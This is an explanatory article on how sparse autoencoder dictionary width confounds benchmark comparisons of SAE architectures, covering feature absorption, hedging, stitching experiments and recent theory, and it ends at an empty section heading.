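# Dictionary width as a confound in sparse autoencoder benchmark comparisons

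## What dictionary width is and how it can distort a comparison

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model to break that activity into parts a person can understand. Its dictionary width is the number of parts it has available. Researchers choose this number before training, say 4,096 or 65,536, and there is no agreed right value. Papers that introduce a new SAE design usually report that it scores higher than older ones. Those scores depend on width as well as design, so a higher score may be due to the design or to the width used in the comparison.

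### Activations, latents and L0

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer it holds a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector, which has 768 entries in GPT-2 small and 2,304 in Google's Gemma-2-2B. Single entries are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. A common explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. If that is right, 2,304 entries are too few to give each feature its own, and separating the features requires a longer list.

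An SAE supplies the longer list. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) describe the basic version in *SAEBench*. In slightly different notation, it is:

$$h_i = \max(0,\; e_i \cdot x + c_i) \quad \text{for each latent } i$$

$$\hat{x} = b_D + W_D h$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i h_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector and $h$ is a much longer vector with one entry per latent. The dictionary width is the number of entries in $h$. The first line is the encoder, which computes a value for every latent from that latent's own weights $e_i$ and offset $c_i$, then sets negative values to zero (an operation called ReLU). A latent fires when its value is positive. The second line is the decoder. Each latent has a corresponding column of $W_D$, which is a direction in activation space. The reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of the firing latents' directions, each scaled by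 the latent's value, plus a constant. The loss adds the reconstruction error to a penalty on latent activity, weighted by $\lambda$, which keeps the number of firing latents small.

L0, the average number of latents that fire on one token, is easy to confuse with width, but the two can vary independently. At an L0 of 40, a 4,096-latent SAE uses about 1% of its dictionary on each token, while a 65,536-latent SAE uses about 0.06%. The wider SAE also has many more weights. On Gemma-2-2B, its encoder and decoder matrices contain roughly 302 million, compared with 19 million for the narrower one.

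Karvonen and colleagues use an extreme case to show why reconstruction at a given L0 cannot determine which SAE is better. An infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly by giving each one its own latent, but it would explain nothing.

### The architectures that recur

"Architecture" here means the activation function and the training loss. The ReLU SAE is the version described above. Its penalty applies to a latent's strength as well as to whether it fires, so training shrinks the strengths and makes reconstruction worse. The Gated SAE addresses this by using separate steps to determine whether a latent fires and to estimate its strength, and it applies the penalty only to the first step.

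TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the $k$ largest latent values on each token, setting the rest to zero, so the researcher can choose L0 directly. BatchTopK applies the same rule to a batch of $B$ tokens, keeping the $B \times k$ largest values across the batch, so a complicated token can use more latents than a simple one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the batch rule.

JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each latent and sets the latent to zero when its activation falls below that threshold. Its penalty counts the active latents instead of summing their activations. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* that this leaves no direct way to set L0, so reaching a target L0 takes extensive tuning.

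The Matryoshka SAE changes the loss more deeply, and it does so because of width. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, start from the problem that a larger dictionary captures more concepts but also gives sparsity more chances to split or absorb the general ones. Their answer is to train several nested dictionaries at once. With $\mathcal{M}$ as the list of nested sizes, the loss is

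$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\| x - \left( W_D^{(0:m)} h_{0:m} + b_D \right) \right\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $0{:}m$ picks out the first $m$ latents and the last term is an auxiliary loss, borrowed from TopK training, that revives latents which have stopped firing. At a width of 65k the sizes are 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. The first 2,048 latents must reconstruct the input with no help from the others, then the first 6,144 must do so, and so on. Early latents appear in all five reconstructions and have to be broadly useful. The last 34,816 appear only in the full one and are free to specialise.

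On Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues combine this loss with the BatchTopK rule. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is the special case in which $\mathcal{M}$ contains only the full width. A 65k Matryoshka SAE also contains smaller SAEs, including one of width 2k, so it is slightly odd to say that it and an ordinary 65k SAE have equal width.

### What SAEBench contains

SAEBench, a project led by Adam Karvonen and Can Rager, is the public test suite most often used to compare these designs. It reports eight scores. The beta came out in December 2024 and version 1.0 in March 2025.

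| Score | What it measures | Better |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | How well the language model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations | Higher |
| Automated interpretability | How well a second language model predicts where a latent fires from a written description of it | Higher |
| Sparse probing | How accurately a classifier detects a labelled concept from only the k most relevant latents | Higher |
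| Feature absorption | How much of a general concept (a word's first letter) other latents carry in place of the main ones | Lower; the published plots show 1 minus the score, where higher is better |
| RAVEL | Whether editing latents changes one fact about an entity and leaves its other facts alone | Higher |
| Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) | Whether switching off a few latents rids a biased classifier of its bias | Higher |
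| Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) | Whether switching off one class's latents harms the detection of that class only | Higher |
| Unlearning | Whether suppressing latents removes dangerous biology knowledge and spares other knowledge | Higher |

Karvonen and colleagues do not combine the eight scores into one number, because any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide trade-offs. Anyone who claims that one architecture "wins on SAEBench" therefore needs to say which score they mean.

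The suite also includes SAEs for comparison. The team trained seven architectures (the six above and P-annealing, another variant of the sparsity penalty) at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k, with target L0 values of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640. They trained them on one layer each of Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, and gave every SAE the same data in the same order. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) counts 252 SAEs in total. Because the grid covers every combination, one can vary width while holding the architecture fixed, or the reverse.

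Most users of the benchmark test one new architecture rather than training a full grid of SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues recommend that they train several SAEs with L0 between 20 and 200, alongside directly comparable baselines. Many of the scores correlate closely with sparsity, so at a single L0 a difference in sparsity could be mistaken for an improvement. The same reasoning applies to width, but their guide doesn't recommend training SAEs at a range of widths.

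### Confound and interaction

It helps to treat a score as a function of three things. Write $S(a, n, s)$ for the score of an SAE with architecture $a$, width $n$ and L0 $s$. Someone who asks whether architecture A beats architecture B at a given width and sparsity wants the gap

$$G(n) = S(A, n, s) - S(B, n, s)$$

with everything except the architecture equal. Two different things can go wrong with it.

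One is a confound. Suppose a researcher measures A at width $n_1$ and B at width $n_2$. Leaving out $s$, which stays fixed, the difference they see is

$$S(A, n_1) - S(B, n_2) = G(n_1) + \left[ S(B, n_1) - S(B, n_2) \right]$$

The bracket is the effect of width on B alone. It has nothing to do with A, and from the two published numbers nobody can work out how large it is. The scores in this table are invented:

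| Invented scores, higher is better | 16k | 65k |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| Architecture B | 0.70 | 0.60 |

A is better than B by 0.02 at both widths, but when the widths differ, the narrower SAE comes out ahead. Comparing A at 16k with B at 65k gives A a lead of 0.12, of which 0.10 is due to width. If the widths are swapped, B leads by 0.08, which is the wrong order.

Shi and colleagues note that published comparisons involving Gated and TopK SAEs differ in how they match widths, among other things. Matching the stated width may also not be enough. Some latents, called dead latents, never fire after training, so two SAEs with a stated width of 65k can differ several-fold in their number of live latents. Shi and colleagues cite an SAE for the model Claude 3 Sonnet with 34 million latents, of which roughly 12 million were live. They also report that, without countermeasures,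 up to 90% of latents can die in very wide TopK SAEs.

SAEBench itself seems to have had this problem. In a March 2025 update to the project's web page, Karvonen and colleagues report that ReLU SAEs showed reduced absorption in the beta results, but showed the most absorption of all after the team improved the ReLU training recipe. They believe a high share of dead latents caused the earlier result. An SAE with many dead latents is effectively narrower, so this looks like a width confound between SAEs of equal nominal width. The explanation is plausible, but the recipe changed as a whole, so no test isolated the effect of dead latents.

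The other problem is an interaction, and it survives perfect matching. Here $G(n)$ itself changes with $n$. These scores are invented too:

| Invented scores, higher is better | 4k | 16k | 65k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture A | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Architecture B | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gap (A minus B) | −0.06 | 0.00 | +0.10 |

Each column is a fair comparison, but the ranking reverses between widths, with B ahead at 4k and A clearly ahead at 65k. Two careful groups working at those widths would reach opposite conclusions, and both would be right about what they measured. In a milder and probably more common case, the same method wins at every width but the size of the gap changes, for example from 0.10 at one width to 0.02 at another. Averaging over widths doesn't solve the problem, because the mean gap in the table is about 0.01, which doesn't describe the result at any of the three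 widths.

Comparing SAEs at the same width removes the confound, but the gap between two kinds of SAE can still depend on which width is chosen. Showing this dependence requires measuring the gap at several widths and reporting each result. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs at several widths, and they acknowledge in an online update that the advantages of Matryoshka SAEs are most apparent at 65k and may be smaller or absent at lower widths.

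L0 can cause both problems in the same way, and it is harder to match than width. Researchers can set the width exactly, but in architectures that rely on a penalty, L0 is a result of training and is close to the target at best. Leask and colleagues mention that, for this reason, an early evaluation of JumpReLU directly compared SAEs with significantly different sparsity.

### Why no width is the natural one

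An interaction would matter less if one width were correct, because researchers could then run every comparison at that width. The obvious candidate is the true number of features in the language model, with one latent for each.

Nobody knows how many features a language model has. Shi and colleagues' notation distinguishes this number from the dictionary width, which researchers choose. They also repeat a caution from the release of Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's large public collection of SAEs, that having 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features, because many latents probably overlap. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with known features, makes the widely shared assumption that SAEs for language models always have fewer latents than the model has features. To reproduce this shortage, it recommends SAEs with 4,096 latents on data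 that, according to Shi and colleagues, contain 16,384 features.

Researchers might not need to account for dictionary width if SAEs of increasing width settled on the same units, with the wider ones adding to a stable list. Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit splits into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2 small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared them using a method they call stitching.

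Stitching adds latents from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. The error should fall if an added latent carries information the smaller SAE lacked, and rise if the smaller SAE already had that information, because the reconstruction then counts it twice. Testing every combination would take far too long, so the method first sorts the latents into two groups. For each latent in the larger SAE, it finds the most similar decoder direction in the smaller one, measured by cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). A latent with a similarity below 0.7 counts as novel. One above 0.7 is called a reconstruction latent, meaning a copy or variant of something the smaller SAE already has.

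Between the 768-latent and the 1,536-latent SAE, 657 of the 1,536 latents were novel, or 43%. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure". Its nearest relatives in the small SAE have a similarity of only about 0.3, and the small SAE's error rises about twice as much as the larger one's on text where this latent is active. An earlier write-up, Bussmann and Leask (2024), in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, gives the outcome of inserting each latent on its own:

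| Effect on the small SAE's error | Novel latents | Reconstruction latents |
|---|---|---|
| Error falls | 628 | 281 |
| Error rises | 29 | 598 |

Inserting all 657 novel latents together cut the squared error by almost 10%. Not all of that reduction should be attributed to recovering missing information, because the novel latents also raise L0, and allowing more active latents usually lowers the error. But the reconstruction latents raise L0 too, and two thirds of them increased the error, so the difference between the two groups is hard to attribute to L0.

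Reconstruction latents cannot just be added, so Leask and colleagues replace latents in the small SAE with the related group from the larger one. On average this lowers L0, because the larger SAE represents similar information with fewer active latents. Adding the novel latents and then swapping the rest gradually turns the small SAE into the larger one, and they repeated this up to 12,288 latents. The workshop paper *Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes* reports the same two kinds of latent in Pythia-410M, and they also appeared in two Gemma Scope SAEs.

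Bussmann and Leask summarise the share of new latents as about 35%, and Bussmann and colleagues later write that only a third of the latents are novel when the width doubles. Both figures are below the 43% for the GPT-2 pair, the only one with published counts. The share also depends on the cut-off, which Bussmann and Leask say they set at 0.7 "somewhat arbitrarily"; the Gemma Scope comparison used 0.4. If a doubled dictionary kept every old latent and used every added one for something new, the new share would be 50%, which is higher than any published figure. In the GPT-2 pair, 879 latents in the larger SAE represent what at most 768 represented in the smaller one, so at least 111 of the added latents are finer or overlapping versions of old ones.

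Chance differences between training runs explain little of this. When Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs of the same width, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other.

Stitching shows that narrow SAEs are incomplete, but Leask and colleagues use a second experiment to argue that a wide SAE is not a better list of features. Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in a smaller one, as if the larger SAE had fused them. For example, a small SAE might have three latents for colours and three for shapes, and use two of them to represent a blue square. An SAE with nine latents can give each combination its own latent and use only one, which is sparser. Leask and colleagues looked for such fusions by training a "meta-SAE" with 2,304 latents on the 49,152 decoder directions of a wide SAE. With about four latents active per direction, the meta-SAE explained 55%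 of the variance. It decomposed a latent for Einstein into latents for science, famous people and Germany, among others.

Shi and colleagues fairly object that the stitching procedure splits a continuous range of similarities into two categories, and that the meta-SAE uses only decoder weights, without testing activations or the model's behaviour. Neither experiment shows what the language model's own units are, or whether it has any. But comparing architectures requires only the weaker result that narrow SAEs miss some features, while wide ones add features and also divide existing ones differently. Leask and colleagues found no width at which this stops, and they advise choosing the width to suit the task. A benchmark run at 65k is therefore not inherently more valid than one at 4k.

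## Theory and synthetic data: why adding latents changes what they learn

Leask and colleagues found that SAEs of different widths divide the same activations differently. A small calculation shows that this happens because the best way to reconstruct an input using only a few active latents depends on how many latents are available.

### A parent and a child

Suppose a language model has two features: A for "this word starts with S" and B for "this word is *short*". Every input with B also has A, so A is the parent and B the child. A fires on 25% of inputs and B on 5%. Their directions are orthonormal (perpendicular, with length 1), each feature adds its direction exactly once when it fires, and the SAE has no bias terms. That leaves three kinds of input:

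| Input | Share of inputs | Activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | 75% | (0, 0) |
| A alone | 20% | (1, 0) |
| A and B | 5% | (1, 1) |

Start with an SAE that has one latent, whose decoder direction is a unit vector $d = (d_1, d_2)$. The best reconstruction of $x$ along $d$ uses the value $d \cdot x$ and leaves a squared error of $\|x\|^2 - (d \cdot x)^2$. The average of $\|x\|^2$ is 0.30 whatever $d$ is, so the best direction is the one that maximises

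$$0.20\,d_1^2 + 0.05\,(d_1 + d_2)^2 = 0.25\,d_1^2 + 0.10\,d_1 d_2 + 0.05\,d_2^2$$

The maximum is the larger eigenvalue of the matrix with rows (0.25, 0.05) and (0.05, 0.05), which is about 0.262. Its eigenvector is about (0.97, 0.23), so the best single latent tilts from A towards B.

The tilt lowers the average error from 0.050 to 0.038. It adds a small error on the common inputs with A alone (0.05 instead of 0) but reduces the large error on the rare inputs with both features (0.55 instead of 1). The latent fires on the same 25% of inputs either way, so the tilt does not change L0. This is called feature hedging, where a latent mixes in part of a related feature that has no latent of its own.

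Now add a second latent. At least two solutions reconstruct every input perfectly:

| | Faithful solution | Absorbing solution |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1: encoder, decoder | A, A | A − B, A |
| Latent 2: encoder, decoder | B, B | B, A + B |
| Active latents on A alone | 1 | 1 |
| Active latents on A and B | 2 | 1 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L0 | 0.20 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.30 | 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25 |

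In the absorbing solution, latent 1 does not activate on the word *short* because its encoder subtracts B from A and gets zero. Latent 2 reconstructs both directions by itself. The two solutions reconstruct the input equally well, so the sparsity penalty pushes training toward the one with fewer active latents, which is called feature absorption. Latent 1 still looks like a "starts with S" latent, but it does not activate on a fifth of the words that start with S.

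Adding the second latent therefore changes latent 1's encoder, which responds positively to B at a width of one and negatively at a width of two.

More children make both problems larger. Suppose A has four children, each firing on 5% of inputs and never two at once. A single latent now points 0.92 towards A and 0.19 towards each child. With five latents, the faithful solution has an L0 of 0.45, while the absorbing one still has 0.25. If each added latent absorbs one child, latent 1 goes from firing on 100% of A's cases to 80%, 60%, 40% and finally 20%. If a fifth child covered the remaining cases and was absorbed too, latent 1 would never fire, and the general feature would have split completely into specific ones.

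Extra latents can lower L0 even without a hierarchy. Suppose A and an unrelated feature C fire independently, on 25% and 20% of inputs. Two faithful latents have an L0 of 0.45. Adding a third latent that fires in place of the other two when both features are present lowers it to 0.40, provided the encoder has a bias so that it can detect the combination. The blue-square latent in Leask and colleagues' example works this way.

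### Absorption in trained toy models

The calculation compares solutions but doesn't show that training finds the absorbing one. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, tested this on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. One feature fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. They trained an SAE with four latents on 100 million activations, using an L1 penalty, which increases the loss in proportion to the sum of the latent values.

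When all four features fired independently, the SAE recovered each one perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features fire only alongside the common one, keeping its overall rate at 5%. The SAE learned the absorbing solution in the table above, while the latents for the two independent features stayed correct. Since the width, the penalty and the firing rates had not changed, the hierarchy must have caused the absorption.

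They also loosened the assumptions, because real features are less tidy. When the parent's strength varied from input to input, its latent fired weakly on inputs with the child instead of not firing at all. Its value was 0.22 when both features had strength 1, and zero when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When 5% of the child's firings occurred without the parent, the parent's latent dropped to 0.67 on shared inputs, compared with 1.00 when the parent occurred alone. They call this partial absorption, and a strict test that counts only latents that don't fire would miss it.

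They also report absorption in a BatchTopK SAE trained on 12 features. BatchTopK fixes L0 in advance, so absorption cannot lower L0, but absorption does free a place among the active latents for another feature.

Their proof covers the same parent and child. A number $\delta$ between 0 and 1 sets how much the child's latent absorbs:

$$e_1 = f_A - \delta f_B, \quad e_2 = f_B, \quad w_1 = f_A, \quad w_2 = f_B + \delta f_A$$

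where $e$ stands for encoder directions and $w$ for decoder directions. On an input with both features, latent 1 has the value $1 - \delta$ and latent 2 has the value 1. The decoder then writes $(1-\delta) f_A + f_B + \delta f_A$, which is exactly $f_A + f_B$. Reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$, and the expected L1 penalty, before weighting, is

$$p_{AB}(2 - \delta) + p_{A}$$

with $p_{AB}$ the probability of both features and $p_A$ the probability of the parent alone. In the worked example this is $0.30 - 0.05\delta$. More absorption always lowers the loss as long as the child fires at all.

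The proof makes strong assumptions, namely that the features are perpendicular and fire at exactly one strength, and that the SAE has no biases. It compares only this one family of weights, so some other solution could have an even lower loss. It also lets $w_2$ grow longer as it absorbs, which many SAEs prevent by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. This difference matters little, because absorption still lowers the penalty when directions have unit length. The penalty on an input with both features is then $(1-\delta) + \sqrt{1+\delta^2}$, which falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1. The total saving shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.03.

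The proof assumes that B already has a latent, and width affects whether a feature like B gets one. Each general feature in a language model may have hundreds of specific children, and a wider dictionary can give more of them a latent. The toy model therefore predicts more absorption at greater widths, and Chanin and colleagues measured higher rates in the wider of two sets of released SAEs.

### Hedging in narrow dictionaries

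If absorption were the only problem, researchers could use narrow SAEs. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, argue that this only exchanges one distortion for another. They trained SAEs with a single latent on two perpendicular features, changing how often the features fired together:

| Relation between the features | What the single latent learned | Effect of a stronger L1 penalty |
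|---|---|---|
| Independent | The first feature only; the decoder's bias picked up the second | Not the cause of the problem |
| Second fires only with the first | The first plus a positive part of the second | None |
| Second is more likely with the first | The first plus a positive part of the second | Can remove the mixing |
| Second is less likely with the first | The first minus a part of the second | None |

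The second row uses the same firing rates as the worked example. The latent's similarity to the child was about a quarter of its similarity to the parent, close to the calculated ratio of 0.24 (0.23 / 0.97). A stronger penalty helps only in the third row, where the mixture makes the latent fire on some extra inputs. With two latents instead of one, the SAE recovered both features in the third and fourth rows. Enough width therefore solves the problem for features that are merely correlated, but for a parent and child it replaces hedging with absorption.

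Measuring hedging in a language model is harder because nobody knows the true features. Chanin and colleagues get around this by adding latents to a trained SAE. If an old latent contains part of a missing feature, giving that feature its own latent should pull the part out. They add 64 latents, keep training, and train an unextended copy on the same text for comparison. The hedging degree is

$$h = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Big( \|\text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{new}})\| - \|\text{Proj}(\delta_i, W_{\text{rand}})\| \Big)$$

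Here $L$ is the number of old latents and $\delta_i$ is the difference between old latent $i$'s decoder directions in the two SAEs. The first term measures how much of that difference lies along the 64 new directions. The second subtracts the amount that 64 random directions would capture by chance. The formula uses decoder directions because, when a new child latent absorbs part of an old parent, the parent's encoder changes but its decoder does not.

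On layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, they measured the hedging degree of SAEs with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents. It was much higher in narrow SAEs, especially at 4,096 latents and below, and was still above zero at 65,536. Varying L0 from about 5 to 200 had far less effect. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than SAEs with an L1 penalty, perhaps because the penalty discourages some of the mixing, as in the third row of the table.

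Some of the drop in hedging as width grows may come from how hedging is measured. The number of added latents stays at 64, while the average is taken over all the old ones. Adding 64 latents enlarges a 128-latent dictionary by half and a 65,536-latent one by 0.1%, and most latents in the larger dictionary probably have nothing to do with the 64 new features. The average would then fall even if each affected latent hedged as much as before. So the finding that hedging persists at 65,536 latents is more reliable than the exact shape of the curve.

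In one example, the researchers added one latent to an 8,192-latent SAE, and it learned to fire on references to CSS stylesheets in web pages. The existing latent whose component in the new latent's direction decreased the most fires on "rel", an HTML attribute that web pages use mainly to link stylesheets. The new concept seems to be a special case of the old one, as the toy model predicts.

### The inner levels of a Matryoshka SAE

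Matryoshka training counters absorption through its inner levels. If latent 1 must reconstruct the input alone, its failure to fire on *short* raises the error at that level, because latent 2 isn't there to add A to the reconstruction. But an inner group of latents is in effect a narrow SAE, so it hedges. Chanin and colleagues conclude that Matryoshka SAEs reduce absorption but increase hedging.

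They propose balancing hedging against absorption by giving each level's loss its own weight $\beta_m$. A weight of zero on every inner level gives an ordinary SAE, and a weight of one gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. Hedging adds a positive amount of the child to the parent's encoder and absorption adds a negative amount, so an intermediate weight might make the two cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, an inner-level weight of 0.25 made them cancel almost exactly. When the children had different frequencies, no single weight worked for all three. The best choice left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common. Training started from the correct solution, so the experiment tests whether the SAE stays there, not whether it can get there.

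Chanin and colleagues then trained 32,768-latent Matryoshka SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with inner levels of 128, 512, 2,048 and 8,192 latents and ten random seeds per setting. They set each level's weight to a fixed multiple of the next larger level's. With a multiple of about 0.75, the SAEs beat both the ordinary and the standard Matryoshka SAE on TPP, sparse probing and feature splitting, and still did well on absorption. SCR instead improved at higher multiples. They say they do not fully understand why, since SCR and TPP should measure the same thing.

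The smallest level here has 128 latents, while the smallest level in Bussmann and colleagues' 65k SAE has 2,048. Two Matryoshka SAEs with the same total width could therefore hedge by quite different amounts.

The tradeoff between hedging and absorption also suggests that the effect of width should depend on architecture. In a narrow dictionary, few child features have latents, so there is little absorption for Matryoshka training to prevent, and its inner levels add hedging. In a wide dictionary, an ordinary SAE absorbs more, so Matryoshka training has more absorption to prevent. The Matryoshka SAE's lead over BatchTopK should therefore grow with width on scores sensitive to absorption. This fits Karvonen and colleagues' remark that its advantages are clearest at 65k, though the toy models can't be used to predict how fast the lead should grow or at what width it begins.

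### Disagreements in the 2026 theories

Three papers from 2026 try to turn these mechanisms into more general theory. They disagree partly because they ask about different objects.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, asks what must be true of any solution that no small change can improve. He studies an idealised SAE with an L1 penalty and no encoder, so that each input gets its best possible latent values. For each latent $d$, a locally optimal solution must satisfy

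$$-\cos(\theta_d) \in \text{Convex Hull}\left( \left\{ \frac{\bar{z}^{[i]}}{|\min_j \bar{z}^{[j]}|} \;\middle|\; z_d^{[i]} = 0 \right\} \right)$$

The left side lists the negated cosine similarities between latent $d$'s direction and each other latent's direction. The right side collects the other latents' values on inputs where $d$ is off, shifted to have mean zero and scaled so that "off" equals −1. The convex hull is the set of all weighted averages of those points. Roughly, the condition requires the other latents to vary enough when $d$ is off.

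In the worked example, this condition rules out the faithful solution but not the absorbing one. In the faithful solution, B is always off when A is off, so the set on the right contains only −1. The two directions would therefore need a cosine of 1, but they are perpendicular. In the absorbing solution, the directions have a cosine of 0.71. When latent 1 is off, latent 2 is sometimes off (−1) and sometimes on (19), and the negative of the cosine, −0.71, lies between those values. The condition also holds with the latents swapped.

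Dorrell concludes that splitting and absorption are one phenomenon. Both turn a hierarchy into mutually exclusive categories, but absorption also keeps a category for whatever fits none of the specific ones. A companion condition covers features missing from the dictionary. If an SAE has a latent for dogs but none for labradors, the dog latent must include part of the labrador direction. This is hedging, and it follows from the same principle.

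He also asks whether splitting ever stops as the dictionary grows. If two latents fire on one input, a new latent pointing straight at that input can reconstruct it equally well with a lower L1 penalty. Given enough latents, one optimal solution has a latent for each data point. Fewer suffice when inputs lie along the same ray from the SAE's bias, or so close to the bias that they can be ignored. The worked example has two rays, A and A + B, so a third latent would not help. Language model activations presumably have vastly more rays, which would explain why Leask and colleagues found no natural stopping point.

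Dorrell's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and they leave out the encoder and the activation function. They explain why width matters, but not which architecture it affects most. He checked them on a real SAE for GPT-2 small and found no violations among about 14 million pairs of latents. Violations appeared when he applied the same SAE to French, German or computer code, so the test can detect them.

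Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, ask when one shared direction is cheaper than several specific ones. In their model each child's direction is a parent direction $v$ plus a separate part of length $\alpha$, and $k$ children are active at once. Coding every child costs $\lambda k$, where $\lambda$ is the price of an active latent. Coding only the parent costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$. The parent-only code is cheaper when

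$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, the boundary is 2 for two active children and 1.33 for four. With one active child there is no boundary, because coding that child always gives a lower loss.

Zhang and colleagues call the parent-only outcome "absorption", which is nearly the reverse of the earlier meaning. Their child directions already contain the parent direction, like A + B in the worked example, so the code they count as free of absorption is the one in which specific latents have absorbed the parent. In their appendix, they distinguish three meanings of the word and note that their theorem doesn't cover Chanin and colleagues' meaning, so the two papers' predictions can't be compared directly.

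The boundary matched all 30 synthetic settings to within 15%, but that check computed the two costs directly, without training any SAEs. Trained TopK SAEs came within one step of the predicted sparsity setting in 12 of 16 cases. The four misses all had 16 children, and those SAEs learned a mixture of parent and child latents. Zhang and colleagues' preregistered test failed on released SAEs for Pythia-160M, with a correlation of +0.41 when they had required −0.6 or lower. A replacement measure, developed on one set of word families and then frozen, gave correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 at two layers on new families. That is decent evidence that parent and child directions have some regular structure, but it is little evidence about width, because the formula has no term for width.

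*A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (Plascencia, 2026) tests whether training reaches the solutions that theory describes. The data have 256 features in 64 dimensions, and a varying share of the features form parent–child pairs. An earlier proof for two features shows that the best dictionary merges a pair, with one latent for the parent and one for the combined direction. Plascencia trained 200 plain ReLU SAEs across ten settings. None recovered all 256 features, and none contained a merged latent. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method, across 165 settings, gave the same result.

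The SAEs instead reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but most of their directions matched no true feature. The average cosine similarity between a true feature and its closest latent ranged from 0.47 to 0.73 across settings, below the 0.95 required for recovery. Width was one of the few things that helped. In the one direct comparison, doubling the latents from 256 to 512 raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Splitting appeared only at 512 latents, in 5 of 20 runs.

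This result is a reason not to assume that trained SAEs reach the theoretical optimum, but it doesn't refute the absorption experiments. The SAEs were hardly sparse, with roughly 75 to 125 latents active on a typical input, counting even tiny values, while the data had only about four to eight active features. With more active latents than dimensions, an SAE can reconstruct well using almost any set of directions. The nested children were also very rare, appearing in about one input in 1,000. In Chanin and colleagues' formula, the benefit of absorption is proportional to that rate, so the pressure to absorb was about fifty times weaker than in the worked example. Plascencia lists several possible causes, including the encoder, the number of features and the path training takes, but doesn't determine which is responsible.

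### SynthSAEBench and the missing width sweep

These toy models are too small or too simple for ranking architectures. *SynthSAEBench* is designed to resemble a language model more closely. Its 16,384 features share 768 dimensions, so their directions overlap. The most common features have a firing probability of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and about 34 are active on a typical input. About two thirds of the features (10,880) belong to 128 trees, in which a child can fire only with its parent and siblings never fire together. There are also weaker random correlations between features across the whole set.

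At the recommended width of 4,096, most features lack a latent, so hedging should occur. Because the true features are known, the benchmark can score each latent directly. Its scores include the average cosine similarity between latents and their matched features, and F1, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of the feature's firings that the latent detects).

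The benchmark's first results cover five architectures, each at L0 values from 15 to 45 with five random seeds. The architectures are ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU, BatchTopK, Matryoshka and Matching Pursuit. Matching Pursuit picks latents one at a time and subtracts each one's contribution before choosing the next.

| Architecture | Reconstruction | Match to the true features |
|---|---|---|
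| Matryoshka | Poor | Best, with F1 up to about 0.88 |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | Intermediate, close to each other | Intermediate, close to each other |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | Poor | Generally poor |
| Matching Pursuit | Best | Poor |

The Matryoshka result held across changes in feature overlap, correlations, firing rates and tree depth. The only exception was that the plain ReLU SAE had the best cosine similarity when feature strengths varied widely. The Matching Pursuit result shows that better reconstruction doesn't guarantee a better match to the true features, because its reconstruction improved as features overlapped more while its match got worse.

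The set-up may favour the Matryoshka SAE. Its smallest level has 128 latents, which makes it well suited to holding the data's 128 root features, which are also the most frequent ones. The experiment with deeper trees also used 128 roots, so it didn't test whether this match matters.

The tests vary almost everything about the data, but every SAE in the study has 4,096 latents. Plascencia trained SAEs with 128, 256 and 512 latents but used only one architecture. Neither study can show whether the Matryoshka SAE's lead grows with width, as the trade-off between hedging and absorption suggests, or disappears in a narrow enough dictionary.

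The missing experiment would need fairly little compute. Each *SynthSAEBench* run takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100, so testing five architectures at five widths with five seeds (125 runs) would take about 40 hours, although the widest SAEs would take longer. Including a width of 16,384 latents would be especially informative, because every feature could then have its own latent. This would remove the shortage of latents that causes hedging in ordinary SAEs, but not in the inner levels of Matryoshka SAEs.

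### From known features to language models

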